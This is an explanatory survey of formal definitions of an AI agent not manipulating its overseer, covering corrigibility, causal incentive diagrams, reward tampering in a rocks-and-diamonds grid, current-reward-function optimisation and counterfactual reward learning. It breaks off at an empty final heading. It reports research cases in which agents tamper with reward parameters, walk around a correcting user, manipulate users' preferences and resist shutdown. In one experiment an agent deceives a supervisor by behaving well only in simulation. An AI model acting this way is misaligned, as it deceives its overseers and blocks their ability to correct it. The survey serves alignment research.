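# Formal definitions of not manipulating the overseer, and whether any can be trained

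## Why an agent may manipulate its overseer, and how incentives are modelled

Many AI systems learn from human feedback. Someone rates an answer, corrects a plan or stops a run, and training adjusts the system to score better next time. AI safety researchers call the person or process in this role the overseer. Loosely, a system manipulates its overseer when it raises its score by changing the overseer instead of doing the task. Researchers have proposed several mathematical conditions to rule this out.

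An assistant trained on user satisfaction can raise its score by answering better. It can also do so by making users easier to satisfy, for example by flattering them, lowering their expectations, or steering them away from questions it handles badly. Training reinforces both kinds of behaviour because both raise the score. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a starker example, a future chatbot whose training rewards the time a person spends talking to it. Some users would be better off leaving, but the chatbot can shape the conversation so that they never ask to stop, or ignore their request and open a new chat window. An engineer could find the new window in a log. The shaped conversation is harder to detect because the only visible result is a user who apparently chose to stay.

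### Agents, rewards and feedback

The standard model of learning from reward is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, based only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to outcomes. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a standard reinforcement-learning agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

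The textbook account of reinforcement learning assumes that the designer has found a reward function that is maximised by doing the task well. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. It separates the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. The observed reward depends on sensors, a program that computes the reward, and often people whose feedback trains that program. If the agent acts in the same world as these components, its actions can affect them. Feedback tampering means gaining reward by influencing the feedback, including the person who gives it, instead of doing the task. Everitt and colleagues thought that agents in 2021 mostly lacked the ability for serious tampering, though they mentioned the hypothesis that social media algorithms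 alter their users' emotional state to collect more likes.

Manipulation can also benefit an agent that receives no reward from its overseer. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U (a score over outcomes), while its programmers believe they built it to maximise a different one, U*. Once they notice, they will change the agent, which would lead to a worse outcome as measured by U. According to Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the agent can keep the programmers from noticing, convince them that they prefer U after all, or coerce them into leaving it alone.

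### The 2015 requirement

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the corrigible agent, one that tolerates or assists correction from outside. They gave four requirements. The agent must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off. It "must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers." It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new agents it builds.

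The ban on manipulation is written in ordinary English, but a program needs a quantity to optimise. Soares and colleagues thought it unsatisfactory to define manipulation as well as one can and subtract a penalty whenever it occurs. An agent that gains when its programmers hold a false belief still gains after the penalty is added, so it has reason to search for exotic ways of changing their beliefs that the definition doesn't cover. They objected to the search itself, even if everybody expects it to fail. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, and wanted instead an agent with no such incentive to begin with. The objection matters less for a weak optimiser, which may never find a gap in the definition, but any definition with gaps becomes less reliable as agents improve.

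Soares and colleagues wrote down one formula for manipulation by an agent with a shutdown button. It compares a default action with one that scores worse on the ordinary task but makes the programmers less likely to press the button. An agent that picks the worse-scoring action is giving up task performance to avoid being shut down, which looks like manipulation. Soares and colleagues state that the formula is neither necessary nor sufficient. It can flag innocent behaviour, such as an agent spending extra effort to make sure that a helper program will also obey shutdown commands, because programmers who see this might become less likely to press the button.

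A formula that detects manipulation by the utility an agent gives up to achieve it also misses cases. "Corrigibility" constructs a utility function with a compensation term, so that the agent expects equal utility whether or not anyone presses the button. It proves that such an agent will give up no utility, however little, to change the chance of a press. Suppose this agent faces a coin toss worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The compensation makes it value each action at the utility it expects given that the button stays unpressed. Just watching the coin is worth 5. Building a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails is worth 10, because an unpressed button then guarantees heads. The agent therefore builds the arm, and the formula doesn't detect the manipulation because the agent gives up no utility on its own scale. Similarly, if the programmers would shut the agent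 down on news that it rates as very good, the agent has an incentive to modify the programmers.

One response has been to replace the ban with something a program can check. The 2015 paper separately lists five conditions for the shutdown button alone, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes those five as the definition of corrigibility, which leaves out the general ban on manipulation. Nayebi's agent instead gets a truthfulness score of +1 if every message it sends is true and −1 otherwise, alongside terms for deference, access to the switch and low impact. The truthfulness score is computable wherever each message has a definite truth value, but an assistant that steers someone with well-chosen true statements would still score +1.

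### Causal influence diagrams

Another approach is to ask whether the agent has anything to gain from influencing the overseer, without yet defining "manipulate". One can study this with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what can affect what. Squares represent the agent's decisions, circles represent events, and diamonds represent rewards or utilities. A dotted arrow into a square represents information the agent has when it makes that decision.

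*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts. In the diagram, a square represents the posts the system shows, a circle represents the user's opinions after reading them, and a diamond represents the user's clicks. An arrow runs from posts to opinions because reading can change what people think, and another runs from opinions to clicks because what people think affects what they click. A third arrow runs directly from posts to clicks. A second circle, on the left, represents the opinions the user started with. It feeds a model of the user, and a dotted arrow connects that model to the square.

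*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives two conditions for a recommender to have an incentive to control a user's opinions through its posts. Control over those opinions must be useful to the recommender, and its choice of posts must be able to affect them. An older definition ignored what the agent could actually do, so a chess program always counted as having an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately.

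The instrumental control incentive puts both parts into one formula. Pick a variable X, such as the user's opinions. Leave the agent's actual decision in force everywhere else, but give X the value it would have had under some other decision d. Write U(X_d) for the utility that results. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy and given what the agent observes, there is some d for which

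E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where E stands for the expected value. In words, the agent's best achievable score depends on what its action does *to X*, separately from everything else the action does.

Suppose the recommender can show political or apolitical posts, and political posts leave the user agitated. An agitated user clicks on six posts in ten and a calm one on four in ten, whatever the posts are about. The best policy is to show political posts, for an expected 0.6 clicks per post. If the political post stayed on the screen but the user had the calm mood that an apolitical post would have produced, expected clicks would drop to 0.4. Because the two values differ, there is an incentive on mood.

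If users instead click on six in ten political posts and four in ten apolitical ones, whatever their mood, the recommender still shows political posts and the user still ends up agitated. But changing only the mood would leave expected clicks at 0.6, so the recommender has no incentive to influence it, and the agitation is a side effect.

### What a diagram can and cannot prove

Often nobody has the numbers, and the graph alone can settle part of the question. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to a utility. (Choosing a whole policy for a Markov decision process can count as a single decision, so this is less restrictive than it sounds.)

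If no path leads from the decision to X, then X takes the same value whatever the agent does, and the swap in the definition changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a utility, the swap may change X but not the utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal, so no model with that graph has the incentive. Conversely, if a graph has a path from the decision through X to a utility, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. In one such model, each variable along the path copies its predecessor and every other variable is zero, so the utility equals the decision.

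An arrow from mood to clicks means that mood *can* affect clicks. The second set of numbers above fits the same diagram as the first, but with those numbers mood has no effect on clicks. A missing path therefore rules the incentive out in every model that fits the diagram, while a path that is present shows only that at least one such model contains the incentive.

Even a proof that an incentive is absent holds only if the causal links missing from the diagram are also missing in reality. Everitt and colleagues concede in *Agent Incentives* that the method requires knowing the causal structure, though parts of it follow from design choices, and that the method does not measure an incentive's strength. Carey, Langlois and colleagues add a practical worry about proxies. If a designer removes the incentive to change the user's opinions but leaves an incentive to change another variable that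 changes with them, the agent will shift opinions much as before, even though the diagram correctly shows no incentive to do so.

The recommender's path has two links, one from posts to opinions and one from opinions to the score. Trying to cut the first is mostly hopeless, since any post worth reading may change a reader's mind. The second depends on how the designer computes the score, and several proposed definitions address it.

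### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues modelled feedback tampering in a grid world small enough to work out by hand. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. In the simplest version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

The version with an overseer adds a user tile and two tiles that hold reward parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks. The reward at each step is now

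(diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and the agent can switch it by standing on its tile. Visiting the user tile sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start they are wrong, so the agent earns reward for rocks instead of diamonds. To correct this, the designers rely on the agent not walking around the user and staying off the parameter tiles, but the agent is free to do both.

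A standard agent adds up the rewards it will observe, whichever parameters produce them. The board has one diamond and two rocks. With the intended parameters the agent can observe at most 1 per step, and every rock in the goal area takes something away. With both parameters at +1, every object counts in its favour. The optimal standard agent accordingly sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike. (Agents with other objectives behave differently on the same board.)

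The diagram for this world has two kinds of path from an action to later rewards. The kind that benefits the user goes through the state of the grid, including where the diamonds are. The other goes through the reward parameters. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, so Everitt and colleagues write that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper. They note as an exception that the agent gains nothing by tampering if the current reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

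Two features of the example limit what we can conclude from it. First, whether a move counts as tampering depends on how the designers label the tiles. In a plain Markov decision process, stepping on a parameter tile is a move like any other. It becomes tampering because the designers have declared those tiles to be the reward function and written down the conditions they rely on. Second, the user is about as simple as an overseer could be, always right and impossible to persuade. The agent can still evade this user, so the grid models evasion much better than persuasion.

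### Having an incentive, acting on it, and side effects

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues recommend using incentives to predict a system's behaviour without fully understanding its internal workings. But these predictions concern optimal policies, and there are at least two ways a system can have an incentive to manipulate and still not do so.

An agent that can gain by manipulating a person may do equally well without manipulation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender whose user likes either comedy or drama, with equal probability. The user's past behaviour reveals which. The user watches anything in the preferred genre, and also watches addictive content. The recommender gets a reward of 1 whenever the user watches, so always showing the preferred genre and always showing addictive content are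 both optimal policies. The recommender has an incentive to get the user to watch, but no incentive to choose the manipulative policy over the helpful one.

Training may also produce a system that pursues something else. To check for this, Ward and colleagues needed a definition of intention. Under their definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to bring about that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if he had been certain to get it anyway. The damage to the car was a side effect, since he would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway. The path test for an instrumental control incentive also applies to intention, so a missing path rules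 out both.

This suggests an experiment in which we fix the outcome in advance and see whether the system changes course. Ward and colleagues apply it to agents for CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. One agent was trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end. By this test, it had never intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course.

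The test gives less clear results with language models. In one trial GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused the same request once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that the model had translated the text *in order to* teach the user. More plausibly, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. Testing whether a model intends to change its overseer requires altering that one outcome and nothing else in the prompt, which is difficult.

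Carey and Everitt point out that the 2015 wording, "must not *attempt*", is about intention, and they prefer to define good conduct by behaviour, which outsiders can test more easily. Their condition requires that the agent shuts down when told to, makes sure the human asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, and never leaves the human worse off in expectation by shutting down. They proved that an agent that meets all three requirements has non-negative expected value for the human. The condition still allows manipulation on other matters. In their example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant user would have no reason to stop it because the overall outcome is still positive.

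### Three questions for any definition

The people training a system may be unable to compute a condition that refers to an overseer's true beliefs, or to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, even if the condition is precisely defined.

The path test on its own cannot distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion, which is changing someone's mind in ways the person has good reason to accept, such as by giving true and relevant evidence. A true warning and a convenient lie have the same graph, because both run from the agent's message through the overseer's beliefs to the reward. Where to draw the line between manipulation and legitimate persuasion is a separate dispute.

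A theorem about optimal policies does not show whether a definition has changed the behaviour of any trained system, because training may produce a policy that is not optimal, as it did in CoinRun.

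## Judging future outcomes by the present reward function

A standard agent on the rocks-and-diamonds board gains by switching its reward parameters because its later rewards will be calculated with whatever parameters are in place then. Current-RF (reward function) optimisation removes that gain by having the agent judge every predicted outcome with the reward function it has now. The overseer can still change the function, and the agent will use the new one for its next decision, but expecting a change doesn't raise any plan's current score.

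### One change to the objective

At each step, a current-RF agent predicts the states that would follow from each possible plan and scores them with the reward function currently installed. It carries out the first action of the highest-scoring plan. Then it reads the reward function again, in case the overseer has updated it, and repeats the process.

Write S_t for the state at time t, Θ_t for the reward parameters in force at that time, and R(S_t; Θ_t) for the reward those parameters assign to that state. At step k, with the last step at m, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

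Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed from t = k+1 to m.

A current-RF agent maximises the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over the same steps.

Only one subscript differs. The agent can do nothing about Θ_k, which already has its value when the agent chooses.

Suppose the parameters have their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. An agent could switch the rock parameter to +1 and fill the goal area with the diamond and both rocks. A standard agent expects 3 per step from this plan once it is complete. A current-RF agent scores the same goal area at 1 − 2 = −1 per step, less than the 1 it gets for bringing in the diamond alone.

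Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who encountered the problem in 2007 while designing Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. He proposed that such a program evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. Daniel Dewey, and separately Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, discussed the method in 2011. The later causal analysis showed which incentives the method removes and which it leaves.

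### Planning for a change of goal, or ignoring it

Suppose the agent values rocks today and the overseer switches it to diamonds tomorrow. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Such self-contradictory behaviour is called time-inconsistent (TI). Judging future outcomes by the present reward function doesn't settle whether the agent should expect its own change of goal when it predicts the future. Everitt and colleagues call an agent TI-considering if it expects the change and TI-ignoring if it doesn't.

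A TI-considering agent has a reason to prevent the change to its reward function. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents in general should protect their present goals, because later actions that serve a different goal will probably score poorly by the present one. In the causal diagram, a path runs from today's action to tomorrow's reward function, then to tomorrow's action, the resulting state, and the reward that today's function assigns to that state.

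On the board, the parameters start with the wrong values, +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The agent starts between a wall and the user, and the shortest way to the rocks crosses the user tile. If the agent crosses that tile, the user corrects the parameters, and the agent then tries to keep the diamond in the goal area and the rocks out. Under the present reward function, that earns −1 per step. If the agent takes the slightly longer way around the user, it can keep collecting rocks and reach +2 per step. The optimal TI-considering agent therefore avoids the user, stays off the parameter tiles and gathers rocks.

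This agent never edits its own reward function, but walking around the user still counts as tampering, because the designers were relying on it not to do that. If the user were open to persuasion, the same calculation would favour talking them out of the update, for example by assuring them that the agent is already collecting the right objects.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if today's reward function would govern all its future actions, so by its own calculation it gains nothing by influencing tomorrow's. The designers build in this assumption deliberately, although it is false whenever the overseer updates the reward function. Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same technique in 2016 to make agents that don't resist interruption.

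On the board, this agent takes the shortest route to the rocks, which crosses the user tile. The user then corrects the parameters, and from the next step the agent plans for the diamond. It never goes to the parameter tiles, because that would only lengthen its route.

The good result depends partly on the layout. A TI-ignoring agent neither avoids nor seeks the user, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would go on collecting rocks. It likewise has no reason to lie to the overseer to stop an update, or to point out that the reward function is wrong. It also doesn't prepare for an update, so it might push a diamond into a corner, where nothing can push it out again. Everitt and colleagues note that agents that plan for several possible future reward functions may be more careful about such side effects.

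The choice of variant depends on whether the designers are more worried about accidental changes to the reward function, which a TI-considering agent protects against, or about the user being unable to correct the reward function, which a TI-ignoring agent lets the user do.

### Three assumptions about the reward function

Everitt and colleagues state three assumptions that the guarantees for both variants depend on. Each assumption corresponds to arrows missing from the diagram.

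The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails if others can inspect the function. For example, an agent negotiating with parties who can read its code may gain by rewriting its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.

It must be *uninformative*, meaning it carries no information about how the world will respond to actions. This condition fails if the user's updates reflect things the user knows and the agent doesn't. A TI-considering agent might then tinker with its reward function to see how the user reacts.

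Today's reward function must be *state-based*, meaning that its score for a future moment depends only on the state of the world then, and not on which reward function is in force by then. Everitt and colleagues give no example of a failure when this condition is missing, but one is easy to construct. Suppose today's function reads "score each outcome however the overseer's criteria at that time would score it". Holding this function fixed achieves nothing, because the overseer's future criteria still determine the score. An assistant rewarded for satisfying its user by the user's own later standards is in much the same position.

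Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. Preserving it in this sense still allows the agent to accept an update if every policy that is optimal under the new function is also optimal under the old one. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. This result requires only the private and state-based assumptions. The uninformative assumption is unnecessary because the agent plans as if it would never look at future reward functions.

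In this analysis the reward function is typically a program on a computer, so we can reasonably hope that it is private. An overseer's opinions are not private in this sense, because people act on their opinions. Suppose the user and the agent can both push objects on a board. A TI-ignoring agent that currently values rocks would gain by convincing the user to help with the rocks. The agent's message would change the user's opinions, which would change the user's pushes and the state of the board, without acting through a future reward function. Current-RF optimisation removes the motive to manipulate an overseer in order to influence the feedback, but it leaves other motives for manipulation.

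### Holding a person's preferences fixed

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object that present preferences may be the wrong ones to hold fixed. Their model gives a person a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. Different values of θ can score the same event differently. Among the eight objectives they compare, "initial reward" adds up all outcomes as the person would have judged them at the start:

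Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

Here s_t is the state, a_t is the AI's action, and θ0 is the person's initial cognitive state.

This objective can lock in a person's initial preferences. In one example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates being shown them at −100 before he becomes one and +100 afterwards. If he is already a believer when the system first measures his preferences, its best policy is to keep showing him the theories forever. If Bob somehow stopped believing and asked the system to leave him alone, its best policy would be to convert him back, because it would still judge outcomes by his initial preferences.

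An agent that maximises a person's initial preferences can have reason to change that person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their character, Derek, wants to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. The best policy under his initial preferences is to get him to become a poet and keep him one. Once he is a poet he dislikes it, and his new preferences give every further step a score of −10. A hundred such steps would total −1,000 under his new preferences, but none of this would lower the policy's score under his initial ones.

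In a second example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, which gives him a reward of −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so if the AI raises his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, he drinks two. The reward for this is 0 under his original preferences, a perfect result, but −5 under his new ones, because he now misses a higher target and worries about it.

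Defenders of current-RF optimisation can reply that Derek's unhappiness is a side effect. Carroll and colleagues say an incentive for influence exists whenever every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. An instrumental control incentive also requires the agent to gain from the change. The assistant gains nothing from Derek's dislike of poetry, since his initial preferences would score the outcome just as highly if he could become a poet and still love the idea. The guarantee for TI-ignoring agents covers instrumental control incentives but not side effects. Carroll and colleagues accept the distinction but keep the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are generally less harmful.

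The reply doesn't work for Charlie. His target determines how much he drinks, and the AI gains because that target has changed. The example breaks the guarantee's assumption of privacy, because Charlie's reward function acts directly on the world through what he does. The guarantee is therefore not refuted, but most people's preferences affect what they do, so the assumption will usually be false for human preferences.

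Another reply is that a current-RF agent rereads the person's preferences before every decision instead of holding the initial ones fixed. Carroll and colleagues also analyse this version, and describe it as essentially identical to the TI-ignoring agent. It still pushes Derek into poetry while he has the ambition, but stops once he is unhappy. It would also leave Bob alone if he stopped believing. This removes the worst kind of lock-in, in which the system overrides what someone now wants. It doesn't help Bob while he remains a believer, because he still wants more conspiracy theories each time his preferences are measured, and it helps Derek only after he has found that he dislikes being a poet.

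### Which learning algorithms plan for interference

Many learning algorithms never run the explicit loop of predicting and scoring, so it isn't obvious which variant they resemble. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies the related question of whether an agent learns to take into account that an overseer or some other process can replace its chosen action.

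Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Its estimates settle on a solution of

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and γ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action next time. Overrides don't appear in the equation, so Q-learning arrives at the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered. Langlois and Everitt proved this for cases where the agent tries every action in every state often enough.

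Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of an actual next action in place of the maximum. When someone can override the agent, this could mean the action that the agent's policy would pick, which Virtual Sarsa uses, or the action that was carried out, which Empirical Sarsa uses. The fourth method in the study, an evolution strategy, tries out variations of whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward, without using an equation of this kind.

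In the main experiment, the agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it ends up in the other place. In either place, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Honest completion earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while the exploit earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would use the exploit there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

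Langlois and Everitt also used two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | No | Yes |
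| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | Yes | No |

In the main experiment, each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy learned to deceive the supervisor by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality, and it earned the most reward. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor kept catching them. Langlois and Everitt consider these two arguably the best agents to have, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious. But as the whisky example shows, an algorithm that ignores the supervisor's overrides also ignores damage that it does to itself.

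Everitt and colleagues take these results to suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some forms of Sarsa naturally TI-considering. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments changed the agents' actions but never their reward functions. Besides ignoring interference, a TI-ignoring current-RF agent has to rescore its past experience with the present reward function. An ordinary Q-learning agent trains on the rewards it observes, so on the rocks-and-diamonds board it could still learn that stepping on the parameter tiles increases its reward.

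### Fixed reward models for language models

Developers often train language models in two stages. They first fit a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, and then hold it fixed while reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well on it. This resembles current-RF optimisation in one respect. While the reward model stays fixed, nothing the language model writes can change how later answers are scored, so training doesn't reward attempts to influence an update. The link from the language model's answers to the overseer is missing because of how the developers set up the training, not because of how the language model plans. If the developers then collect new ratings, refit the reward model and train again, the process as a whole resembles an agent that switches to the new reward function after every update.

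Whether a fixed reward model discourages manipulation depends largely on what it has learned. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so the answer may already have misled or flattered them by the time they rate it. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues place standard training on human feedback closer to a "final reward" objective, which judges everything by the preferences the person ends up with. A reward model fitted to such ratings rewards persuasive answers, and it keeps rewarding them when held fixed.

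Their "initial reward" objective better matches a different design, in which developers record what a user wants at the start and then train a chatbot on long simulated conversations. Their example is a therapy chatbot whose user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would learn to encourage these patterns, even if the user would later have come to question them.

Proposals differ on how long to keep updating a reward function. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal to keep adjusting the reward function as the agent learns, using feedback such as users' satisfaction to correct errors. The post argues that the plan won't work. In the terms used here, a standard agent trained this way could gain by making users easier to satisfy, unless its designers also made it TI-ignoring. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*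 explores the opposite idea of ceasing to update an AI's desires before they match a flawed training signal too closely, without claiming to resolve the dilemma. Both arguments are conceptual. A direct test would train the same agent against fixed and updated reward models and compare how it treats the overseer.

### What the agent needs to know

The TI-ignoring version is fairly easy to compute. In Everitt and colleagues' pseudo-code, the agent needs the current state, the current reward parameters, a model that predicts future states under each policy, and a reward function that it can apply to states that haven't happened yet. It doesn't need a model of the overseer, or information about the overseer's true beliefs or what the overseer would have said without the agent's influence. The TI-considering version, which gives the agent a reason to manipulate the overseer, is harder to compute.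 It needs all the same inputs and also a prediction of how the reward parameters will change, which means predicting what the overseer will do. The agent then has to work backwards from the last step, because each decision depends on the ones that will follow it.

Both versions assume that the reward function takes the state of the world as input, but in practice it usually takes only observations, such as camera images. In another version of the board, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds onto its own camera lens. A current-RF agent that scores predicted images has an incentive to do this, because the current reward function rates a picture of a diamond as highly as a diamond. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that the reward function should instead score the agent's beliefs about the world, which can remain accurate even with a picture on the lens. The reward function must then interpret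 those beliefs correctly, but in a neural network they are lists of numbers whose meaning can change with further training.

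## Using the feedback the overseer would have given without the agent's influence

A TI-ignoring agent lets the overseer correct it but doesn't plan for the correction. An agent that tries to learn what the overseer wants can plan ahead. However, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that such an agent still acts on its current values while it learns its future ones, so it has a motive to manipulate what it learns. One remedy is to have the agent aim at what the overseer would have wanted without the agent's influence. The agent can't change that, so it can plan for a correction without having a reason to prevent it.

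### The counterfactual reward function

The designers first fix a baseline policy, a reference behaviour that should have little influence on the overseer. The agent predicts which reward function the overseer would have arrived at if the agent had followed the baseline. It then looks for the policy whose outcomes in the actual world score best under that predicted function. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, it maximises the expected value of

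Σ R(S_t; Θ̃_t),

where S_t is still the actual state and Θ̃_t stands for the reward parameters that would have been in force under the baseline.

The causal influence diagram for this agent contains most variables twice. In one copy, the agent chooses the actions, which affect the states and the reward parameters. In the other, hypothetical copy, the baseline policy chooses the actions. Each reward has arrows from an actual state and from the hypothetical parameters, and no arrow runs from the agent's actual actions into the hypothetical copy. The user's actual feedback is still evidence about the feedback the user would have given under the baseline policy. Under the three assumptions from the previous section (private, uninformative and state-based), the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one.

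Suppose the baseline on the rocks-and-diamonds board is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent has learned by exploring the board that visiting the user corrects the parameters, so it collects the diamond even while the installed parameters still reward rocks. Switching the rock parameter to +1 doesn't benefit the agent, because the hypothetical parameter stays at −1. Unlike the TI-ignoring agent, it doesn't need to pass the user.

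### Rigging and influencing

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a process for learning a reward function should have. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the parent's answer. Banking is easier to succeed in, so a child who adopts the banker's reward function and becomes a banker gets a reward of 10, while one who adopts the doctor's and becomes a doctor gets 1.

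A learning process takes the complete history of actions and observations and returns a probability for each reward function. It is unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to end up with. Formally, after any partial history h, the sum

Σ P(h_n | h, π) e(h_n)

has the same value for every policy π. Here h_n runs over the complete histories, and e(h_n) is the average of the reward functions, weighted by the probabilities that the process gives them after h_n.

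A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. There must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) of each reward function R in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h_n) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h_n), summed over environments.

If the parents are certain to agree, but the child doesn't know which answer they will give, the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", it is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because each career has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks. But the child can still influence it, because whenever the parents would disagree, the choice of parent determines the career.

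Suppose the parents are certain to disagree and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. The child expects 10 − 1 = 9 from asking her and 1 from asking the father, so it rigs the process by asking her. Yet the penalty makes asking her worse than asking the father by both the banker's reward function and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy when another is certain to do better by every reward function it might learn. With a riggable process, an optimal agent always makes such a choice under some relabelling of the reward functions.

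Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because white and black remain equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded. But the agent makes the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

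Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable process defined over a large enough set of environments. This applies to the chess agent, so some uninfluenceable process would also make it lose on purpose. An uninfluenceable process prevents the agent from changing its objective, but the designers still have to choose the right one.

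### A trained counterfactual agent

The counterfactual construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in the envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. It can't do this if the instruction refers to what someone wrote an hour ago, or to what someone *would have* written in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. In the last case, the agent can still put a message in the envelope, but it can't learn from that message what would otherwise have been there.

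They tested the construction with Q-learning on a grid of twelve squares. Money lies just north of the agent and a stethoscope just south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and each step costs 0.1. The baseline policy walks to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats her answer as correct. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and if it asks neither, its reward is the average of the two functions. The scores below use the mother's answer for both agents.

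| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

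In the first case, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but has to hear her say it before the answer counts. In the second, it avoids asking a question whose answer it already knows, because as long as it doesn't ask, it credits itself with half the banker's reward, for a total of 4.9.

The designers supplied the probabilities of the parents' answers, so neither agent had to estimate a counterfactual from data. No one appears to have trained a larger version of a counterfactual reward function.

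### Treating feedback as evidence

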